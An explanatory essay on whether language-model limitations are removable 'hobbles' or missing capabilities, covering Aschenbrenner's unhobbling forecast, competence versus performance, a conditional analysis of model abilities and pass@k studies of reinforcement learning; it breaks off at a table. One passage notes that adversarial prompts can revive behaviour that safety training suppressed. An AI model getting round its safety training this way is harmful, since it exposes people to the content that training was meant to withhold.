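# Whether AI model limitations are removable handicaps or missing capabilities

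## The claim that models are held back, and the sceptical reply

Large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, are now built into chat assistants and into agents that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. The models make mistakes that a competent person would not, lose track of long projects, start each conversation with no memory of the last, and need far more training text than any human could read. Forecasters disagree about the cause of these limitations. Some think the models already have most of the ability they need, and that something removable, perhaps a missing tool or a little missing training, keeps them from showing it. These forecasters call such an obstacle a hobble. Sceptics answer that the ability is absent and that somebody will first have to work out how to build it.

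### How developers make a model, and what they put around it

A model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predicting text well requires both facts and procedures, such as the steps of a sum or the usual course of a proof, so the network learns some of both. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

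Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. Developers may fine-tune the model to imitate sample answers. They may also ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred kind, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Or they may use problems with checkable solutions. For example, the model makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training raises the probability of every token in the attempts that got the right answer. This method is crude. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*AGI is still a decade away*) that it also rewards the wrong turns in attempts that reach the right answer.

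A model by itself only turns text into text. The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary software around it, which does not change the model's weights. The harness assembles the prompt, passes it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request for a web search or to run a piece of code, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It can also supply a kind of memory. According to the software company Tessl, the model in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes notes to a separate file, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

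### Aschenbrenner's argument

The optimistic view takes its vocabulary from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher, roughly his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His forecast rests on three trends. Two of them, training compute and the efficiency of training algorithms, concern base models, and by his figures each was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) a year. He called the third "unhobbling". He pointed out that a person would do badly on a hard maths problem if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind, and that until recently people had used language models in just that way. He estimated that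 chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute on such problems.

He also cited results from SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering problems, where GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks alone and between 14% and 23% inside the harness of an agent called Devin. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, saw success on its agent tasks rise from 5% for the GPT-4 base model to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and then to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and harness. The METR results are the best evidence in the essay because all three come from the same base model, so the gain did not come from more pretraining. But post-training can teach new abilities as well as release existing ones, so the results don't show that the base model already had the ability.

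According to Aschenbrenner, the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory and no information about the user's company. They could not use a computer, apart from a few separate tools. They mostly answered without first working through the problem, and they could hold a short exchange but could not work independently for a week and deliver a finished report.

He got from this list to a remote worker partly by arithmetic. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens over which GPT-4 could reason coherently correspond to a few minutes of work, and several million tokens to months. Going from minutes to months takes about four orders of magnitude more computation when the model is used. He cited Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made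 up for one order of magnitude less training. If language models behaved similarly, he wrote, four orders of magnitude more computation during use would be worth about three of pretraining, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expected the chatbot to become what he called a "drop-in remote worker" once it could also operate a screen and keyboard and had enough context to read the company's documents, as a new employee does in the first month. He thought this would probably take a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, but possibly not much better.

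Aschenbrenner is more careful in his footnotes. He asks why a model would have learned to work on one project for a month, when the internet holds hardly any record of a person's full reasoning over that long, and concludes that the skill "will require a new kind of training". Even in the main text, he writes that the model "just needs to learn a few extra skills", which in ordinary speech means that it lacks them. He also allows that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots but no expert coworkers.

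### The same list, read as a list of absences

An early reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, attacked this weak point. *Questionable narratives of Situational Awareness* grants that prompts and harnesses can improve a model's performance a little, but objects that longer context windows and further post-training mean training new models, and so cannot count as unlocking old ones. Its author argued that the systems lacked the ability to notice what they did not know and to plan how to learn it. A preschooler has that ability, and the author doubted that any of the proposed techniques would bring it out in GPT-4. The author also complained that somebody who claims GPT-4 has the raw intelligence of a bright high-school student can dismiss every counterexample as a hobble, so that no failure counts against the claim. That is fair, but the same problem applies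 to a sceptic who can call every later success a newly built ability.

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an article in the security-law publication Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter argued that the proposed remedies require judgement that models lack. Internet access does not make a model better at choosing sources or less likely to invent them. Chain-of-thought prompting helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each correctly. Kannegieter thought the obstacles could be overcome, but that this would take "new tools and more time".

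Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence is now out of date. He cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. This is strong evidence against anyone who expected a long wait, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 had a latent ability to solve the puzzles, because the score comes from a newer model. *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (Nathan Delisle, 2025) found that Aschenbrenner's estimates mostly held up against public data to June 2025, but listed the unhobbling estimates among those most in need of adversarial checking.

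Karpathy's view falls between the two camps. He told Patel that companies do not hire agents as they would interns because the agents "just don't work". They lack intelligence, cannot use a computer properly, and have no continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience during use. This list is close to Aschenbrenner's, though worded more sceptically. Yet Karpathy considered the problems difficult but surmountable, and guessed that solving them all would take about a decade, a figure he attributed to intuition after some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field. While he was writing nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, coding models kept suggesting a standard component for coordinating eight processors, which he had deliberately replaced with his own code. He thought the models had too much memory of how people usually do it. Patel was gloomier about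 the lack of continual learning. He had called it a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

### What "removable" can mean

Aschenbrenner and Karpathy disagree about these limitations, though both expect them to be removed. A limitation can be removable in at least three ways. Some limitations can be removed by changing the harness and leaving the weights alone. Others can be removed by ordinary post-training, using methods that laboratories already have. The rest require a new training method or a new architecture (the internal design of the network), which somebody must first invent and get to work at scale. "Hobble" is a good name for the first kind but a poor one for the third, since almost any limitation is removable if one may invent the remedy. The second kind is contested because post-training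 can either draw out an ability the model already has or add a new one.

People who agree on the facts about memory can still disagree about whether models are held back. A model holds information in its weights and in its context window, which is the text it is currently processing. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of pretraining but holds some 320 kilobytes of working state per token of context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. Nothing carries over from the context to the weights, so the model loses what it picked up in a session when the session ends. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

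A harness can work around this with notes, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well that works. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the set-up, in which two Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder to write in. After about ten thousand steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. The two models differ in much besides their note-taking, so the badges do not measure memory alone. A further trial gives clearer evidence of the effect of notes. Claude had wrongly noted that a building was on the far side of a mountain instead of the near side, so it fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then had the model compare its notes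 with the verbatim log between sessions, which the company calls dreaming. Claude corrected the entry and reached the next city in just under two thousand steps.

Whether such a system has long-term memory depends on what counts as learning. Anthropic advertises agents with memory files and dreaming as "self-learning systems", while Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes deployed models as "largely static". Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent does better by drawing on its earlier work while the model's weights stay the same. People who care whether the work gets done will say that the harness removed the limitation, but those who define learning as a change in the learner will say that the model still cannot learn and only has notes stored outside it.

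Whether a model is held back or lacks a capability matters because the remedies differ in the time and resources they need. Anyone with access to a model can build a better harness within weeks, and it improves models that are already on the market. Post-training needs the weights and a training budget, but a laboratory can schedule it and, as Aschenbrenner noted, it often costs only a fraction of what pretraining does. Nobody can schedule the invention of a missing capability, and Patel admitted that he could not tell whether continual learning would take five, ten or fifty years. Governments face the same uncertainty with more at stake. Kannegieter argued that if AGI is three years away, they can justify nearly anything to get there first, including nationalising the laboratories, whereas a further decade leaves time for safety work and diplomacy.

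### The 2024 list in late 2026

Harnesses have helped most with memory and with knowledge of the user's company. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes another part of the Anthropic study, in which Claude spent 128 sessions turning some 350,000 internal documents of a software company into a wiki for its own use. Its score on a 25-question test about the documents rose from 13% to 48%. On questions about merger and acquisition documents that required combining several sources, it got 87% right with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. Still, an employee who had settled in would score higher than 48%, and maintaining the wiki takes a good deal of computation. The gains also depend on the model. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement said the same memory helped Fable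 5 three times as much as it had helped the earlier Opus 4.8.

Storing memories in a model's weights still requires a new training method. One candidate is Google's sleep framework, in which the model stops taking input for a while, moves recent information into new parameters, and then trains on examples it generates. In the tests summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a model learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. No product uses the framework yet. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who is sceptical about today's models, is confident about a different method. On Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills through new training, "totally curable".

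Post-training enabled models to deliberate at length. From late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors used reinforcement learning to produce models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and by late 2026 such training was routine. In June 2024 it would have counted as the new kind of training that Aschenbrenner's footnote called for, so a limitation that once required a new kind of training can come to require only routine training while people are still arguing about it. The inability to work independently for a week to finish a project has been only partly overcome. Progress on it depends on both this training and the note-keeping harness, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

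Computer use also came mainly through training, and it has a longer history than the rest of the list. Karpathy told Patel that in OpenAI's early years he had worked on a project called Universe, in which an agent operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. The agent clicked at random and earned rewards so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which already has useful representations of what is on the page. *Claude Fable 5* reports, citing the launch announcement, that by mid-2026 Fable 5 could finish a Pokémon game from the screen image alone, though this is a much narrower task than using the video calls, messaging and office software that Aschenbrenner had in mind. No amount of clicking practice would have unhobbled the Universe agents, because their underlying network had not yet learned to represent web pages.

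## What it means for a model to have a capability

An ability is called latent when a model is claimed to have it but doesn't show it. Anyone making that claim needs to explain what it means to have an ability when the behaviour is missing. Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it in real situations. People who know a language well still abandon sentences halfway and break its rules, which Chomsky attributed to limited memory, distraction and error. He thought linguists had to infer the underlying system of rules from this flawed speech. He also warned that speakers can be wrong about what they know, so linguists cannot simply ask them.

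The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they did know about falling. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he still failed after the researchers had removed the likeliest obstacle, it was safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

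Firestone found that constraints on image classifiers can explain some of their failures, while others seem to reflect a missing capability. For example, some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle, but they must pick a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In contrast, Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People find this task trivial, and Firestone could find no constraint on the networks that would explain the result.

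### Whether a model's failures show what it lacks

A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite competence by panicking. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers studying language models mostly consider the first possibility. If a model passes a test, they ask whether it had memorised the answers, but if it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. To avoid assuming that a model knows things as a person does, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They then collect cases in which models failed for reasons other than a lack of competence.

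Sometimes a model does badly because of the format of the test. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammatical agreement by showing them pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which sentence was better. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking for a judgment. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because judging a sentence is a separate skill from tracking its grammar, much as Chomsky had said of human speakers. In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

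A model may also fail to show an ability because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question did not change, so this is good evidence that the model had an ability that the shorter run hid.

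A model can also fail because something inside the network interferes with a capability it has. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general procedure while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside a model the most direct way to find out whether such interference caused a failure. Researchers can rarely do this for the systems that most interest forecasters. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that there are almost no studies of the internal workings of agents.

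It isn't always clear what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at puzzles that involve taking a change made to one string of letters and applying it to another. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But if the claim was that models can find analogies in any ordered set of symbols, keeping track of an unfamiliar order is arguably part of the ability. The dispute is partly about what ability the researchers meant to test. Aschenbrenner's list of hobbles raises the same difficulty, since remembering earlier decisions is part of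 being able to do a week's work but not of being able to write a good function.

A linguist in the generative tradition, which Chomsky founded, argued for the opposite view in 2023. Replying to the claim that language models are good theories of human language, the linguist argued that these models have no gap between competence and performance, so every failure is a failure of competence. People struggle with a sentence like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" because it overloads their working memory, and with more time they often work it out. When the linguist gave GPT-3.5 a sentence of this type, the model called it nonsensical, and it repeated its answer when told to think a bit longer. On this view, more time doesn't help a language model because its underlying knowledge of language is wrong.

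This experiment is weak because telling a chatbot to think longer doesn't ensure that it does more computation on the problem. GPT-3.5 wrote another short reply. Muennighoff and colleagues later let a reasoning model write more intermediate text before answering, and it did better on difficult maths and science questions. The argument therefore fails as a claim about all language models. It may still be right about GPT-3.5 and nested sentences, since the exchange contains no evidence that the model could parse them.

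### A definition in terms of background conditions

Philosophers have proposed a definition of ability for machine-learning models, called the conditional analysis of model abilities. It adapts an old idea about people, that they can do whatever they would do if they tried. The analysis starts from a simpler view, which its proponents think most researchers in the field hold. A model can do a task, on this view, if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling method and the available tools. A bad prompt therefore doesn't count against the model if another prompt works. The word "reliably" excludes a program that picks every token at random, which would eventually give the right answer to anything.

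The simple view doesn't account for answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints the correct answer without adding anything. Or suppose the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, followed by the same sum, and the model happens to print 57. In real evaluations, models can also answer correctly without the capability being tested, and far more reliably than in these examples. McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another largely by using rules of thumb, such as checking how many words the two had in common. It did worse on examples designed so that these rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

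The proponents therefore add a requirement. A model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across questions whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. When an output is best explained this way, they say the model was "trying" to do the task, without meaning that it has intentions. A wrong output can still count as an attempt.

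An evaluator can test whether an output was an attempt at the task by changing the input. The answer should change if the new input calls for a different one, and otherwise stay the same. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, the evaluator can replace 23 with 24 and expect 58, then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and expect 57 again. A model that passes both checks is probably adding. The model told to print 57 fails the first check because it still prints 57 for 24 + 34. The model that picks a random number is likely to fail the second, since its answer may change when only the wording does. A model that answers 56 to every wording of 23 + 34, and 57 to every wording of 24 + 34, would count as trying to add and getting it wrong.

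The full protocol applies this check on a larger scale. The evaluator writes many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, and uses a test fixed in advance to discard every output that was not an attempt. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model gets 1,000 sums, the evaluator discards 300 irrelevant replies, and 665 of the other 700 answers are right. The model would score 66.5% on an ordinary benchmark, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. The proponents warn against relying on the success rate among attempts when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

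The same arithmetic helps explain safety training. A model trained to refuse harmful requests attempts them less often, but it may succeed just as often when it tries. That would explain why an adversarial prompt can bring the behaviour back. The proponents think that worked examples in a prompt also mainly affect whether a model attempts the task, whereas chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts more successful.

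The check can be too lenient on an unreliable model, though. A model might usually add correctly but make mistakes when a question is worded unusually. Because its answers change with the wording, the evaluator discards them as non-attempts, and the remaining answers come disproportionately from sums that the model answers consistently. This removes much of the unreliability that the evaluator wanted to measure. The check's proponents do say that it is only one way to identify attempts, and that the number of discarded outputs should affect how much one trusts the result. Anyone who uses the check should at least publish that number with the result.

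The check also cannot distinguish a procedure from a complete table of answers. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model that had memorised all the sums would pass. Proponents of the conditional analysis would accept that this model can add two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf would say it is not competent at addition, because a table doesn't help with new cases, as a test on three-digit sums would show. But they don't require the model to add as people do, a demand they call mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a general procedure is a real competence however strange it looks.

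### What failure and success can prove

The definition requires only that some set of background conditions works, which makes success much more informative than failure. Finding one such set establishes that a model has an ability, but to establish that it lacks the ability, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, sampling method and tool that anybody might think of. Under the protocol, an evaluator tries several sets of conditions and, if none works, concludes that the model lacks the ability, although the result shows only that nobody has found the right conditions yet. An evaluator who had tested models on multi-step problems before chain-of-thought prompting became known would have wrongly concluded that some models couldn't solve them.

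Failure is still evidence that a capability is missing, and it is stronger evidence when the most plausible obstacle has been removed. Nobody tried every possible way of teaching Nim, but using sign language removed the most plausible obstacle, so his failure counted for more than that of a chimpanzee who had only heard English. Testing a model with a hundred rewordings of one prompt adds little evidence if it probably failed for lack of time to work through the problem, while one run with much more time may add a lot. If that run also fails, anyone who still calls the ability latent should say what obstacle remains. Otherwise no result could count against their claim. *Questionable narratives of Situational Awareness* makes this objection to the word "hobble".

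The search for good conditions can also go too far, because the prompting procedure may solve the problem for the model. The conditional analysis allows any procedure that turns a question into a prompt, including one that adds 23 and 34 itself and then tells the model to write 57. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, the procedure computes 58 and the model writes it. If the evaluator rewords the original question, the model still writes 57. The arrangement passes both checks if the evaluator sees only the questions and answers, even though the model is just copying the number from its prompt.

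The proponents reply that copying explains the output better than adding does. The evaluator can confirm this by making the procedure put 61 in the prompt while the question remains 23 + 34, since a model that copies will print 61. This works well when the model's surroundings do the whole job, but less well when they do only part of it. Suppose the harness includes a calculator, and the model recognises that the question calls for addition, passes on the right numbers and reports the result. Tampering with the calculator would make the answer wrong, so the model relies on it for the sum, but the model still picked the tool and used it properly. It seems fair to credit the model with getting sums done but not with adding.

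Longer instructions make it even harder to tell whether a model has a capability. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle used it to argue that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, but it also shows how much the instructions can contribute. Anyone who can follow written rules can do nearly anything with a detailed enough rule book, and if that counts as having the ability, almost no ability is missing. Unlimited attempts have a similar effect. Even a program that prints random tokens will eventually succeed if a checker may pick out the correct answer, so it makes more sense to ask about a model's accessible support, the behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget.

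Some cases call for a narrower description of the ability. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. A model might name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models easily reverse such facts when both are in the prompt. The models therefore understand that the relation works in both directions. But the prompt supplies the fact they had failed to recall, so the result does not show that they could have retrieved it from their weights.

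### Where the model ends

All this assumes a boundary between the model and its surroundings. In the conditional analysis, the model is the mathematical function, defined by its weights and architecture, that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. Everything else is a background condition, including the software that cuts text into tokens and the rule for choosing a token from the scores. The proponents admit that this is largely a convention. They suggest counting whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model as part of it, and they accept that a very complicated harness may amount to a new model.

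Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model and its harness together can have abilities that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for instance, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once their harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The textbook compares an agent's stored notes to the notebook discussed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person reliably consults it.

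Whether a failure shows a missing capability can depend on whether the evaluation covers the model alone or the whole system around it. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant on Monday to leave a cancelled product out of Friday's report. The assistant agrees, but on Friday it includes the product, because each session starts with an empty context. To test the model alone, an evaluator puts Monday's conversation back into the prompt. If the report now omits the product, and omits a different one when the conversation names a different one, the model can follow an earlier instruction and only lacked the text. But the manager bought the whole assistant, which cannot remember the instruction as deployed because no part of it carries the instruction over to Friday. If a developer adds a file of notes, the new assistant may well be able to remember it, even though the model's weights have not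 changed.

If a content filter blocked every harmful answer, the deployed system could not give one, but the underlying model still could. Proponents of the conditional analysis therefore distinguish a model's general abilities from its abilities in a particular deployment. To test for the second kind, an evaluator may vary only what could vary in real use, which for a chatbot on a website usually means the user's prompt.

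Retraining, by contrast, replaces the model. Firestone describes image classifiers that label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the category, the networks learned to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could classify by shape but hadn't done so until their environment required it. That is true of the architecture, but it may not be true of the original trained networks, because the networks that classify by shape have different weights. Proponents of the conditional analysis would count these as two models, though they accept that success after very little extra training is indirect evidence about the first.

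Their definition oddly implies that no model can learn continually by changing its weights, because the weights determine which model it is and any change produces a different one. Only something larger can learn this way, such as a deployed system that updates its weights or a training process that produces a series of models. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker is also a system, with a memory and a computer to use, so a laboratory could build it without producing a model that can do the job alone.

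## Repeated sampling as a test

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An evaluator who suspects a latent ability can ask a question a thousand times and see whether a correct answer ever appears. If one does, and it wasn't luck, the model already had the ability but used it unreliably. The test is simple because it doesn't change the weights or the prompt. Researchers have mostly used it on maths and programming problems, to find out whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

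### Pass@k and lucky guesses

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will almost always fail when asked once. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

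In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator has n attempts, of which c were correct, and might simply put c/n into the formula. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives too low a figure on average. Their estimator instead works out how often k attempts, drawn from the n without putting any back, would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

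Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose one of ten attempts was correct and k is 5. A random five of the ten will include the correct one half the time, so the estimate is 50%, whereas putting 1/10 into the first formula gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value.

Evaluators average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at k = 1, but 99.9% at k = 10. Evaluators can therefore tell the two models apart by how their scores change with k, but not by pass@1 alone.

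However, guessing can also succeed when k is large. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Questions without options are harder to guess, though not as hard as they look. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would have about a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Correct programs are much harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests.

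One way to check for lucky answers is to read the reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for grade-school word problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. After reinforcement learning, the model also solved 25, with correct reasoning at least once on 23. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that a model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six it solved, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Most of the rare successes were therefore not luck, but lucky answers made up a larger share on the AIME, where the counts are tiny.

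### Why reward can make a rare answer common

Suppose a base model gives answer y with probability p(y), and a checker assigns the answer a reward R(y). A common form of reinforcement learning looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average reward without moving far from the old ones. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(q, p)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. To find the best q, set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, with an extra constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

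R(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p(y) × e^(R(y)/β), divided by a constant that is the same for every answer. That constant cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

ln(q(a)/q(b)) = ln(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Training adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by β, to their log-odds under the base model. If β is 0.1, a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0, training adds 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A correct answer that began at 0.1%, with a wrong rival at 50%, ends up 44 times as likely as the rival. If all the other answers are wrong too, its probability rises to about 96%. Someone who saw only the scores before and after training would think the model had learned something new. But a correct answer that began at 10⁻¹² would get the same boost and rise only to roughly one in 45 million.

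The second result depends on β. With β below about 0.037, even the 10⁻¹² answer would overtake its rival under the formula. Yue and colleagues dropped the KL term from their main training runs, so the formula doesn't describe those runs directly. Those runs were limited because a model can be rewarded only for answers it produces. The longest run had 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or about 460,000 answers. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly never have come up.

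Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from the reward on a problem when every attempt fails. The usual algorithm scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of its group of attempts and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the reward provides no training signal on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to improve.

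### Four kinds of reach

The mathematics suggests sorting behaviours by how easily a model can reach them. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) sort them by whether they fall within the model's accessible support, meaning the behaviours it can produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They define training as eliciting a capability if it makes behaviours already in the accessible support more likely, and as creating one if it adds new behaviours to that support.

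Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. Well-covered behaviours, such as following a format, already appear in ordinary use, and training makes them more consistent. Rare behaviours hardly ever appear on the first attempt but turn up in a large sample, and the log-odds formula shows how reward can make them common. Behaviours behind a barrier require a series of unlikely intermediate steps before anything earns a reward. They expect reward alone to fail there, and recommend a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. Unsupported behaviours have zero probability under the base model, which needs new information or a different design to produce them.

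The name of a training method therefore doesn't show whether it gives a model new capabilities. Fine-tuning on sample answers is often dismissed as imitation, but samples from a stronger model or a long search can contain solutions the learner would never have found. Reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, despite its reputation for discovery.

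*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation* is a position paper without experiments, and Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator. Its boundary depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the budget, so two laboratories could classify the same behaviour differently. Sampling also can't distinguish a behaviour behind a barrier from an unsupported one, since both produce only failures. The distinction matters because better search might be enough to produce the first but not the second.

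### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in April 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and picture-based problems. The maths models were Qwen2.5 versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark at k = 128, the largest base model's score was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's.

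The trained models solved almost no problems that their base models had missed. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed, and missed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had added no new ways of reasoning and had made the model lose some old ones. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it beat its base at every k, so pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

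The main pattern also appears in newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The smaller model's gain from training stayed between eight and ten points up to k = 64, halved at k = 128 and disappeared by k = 256.

| Test problems | Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
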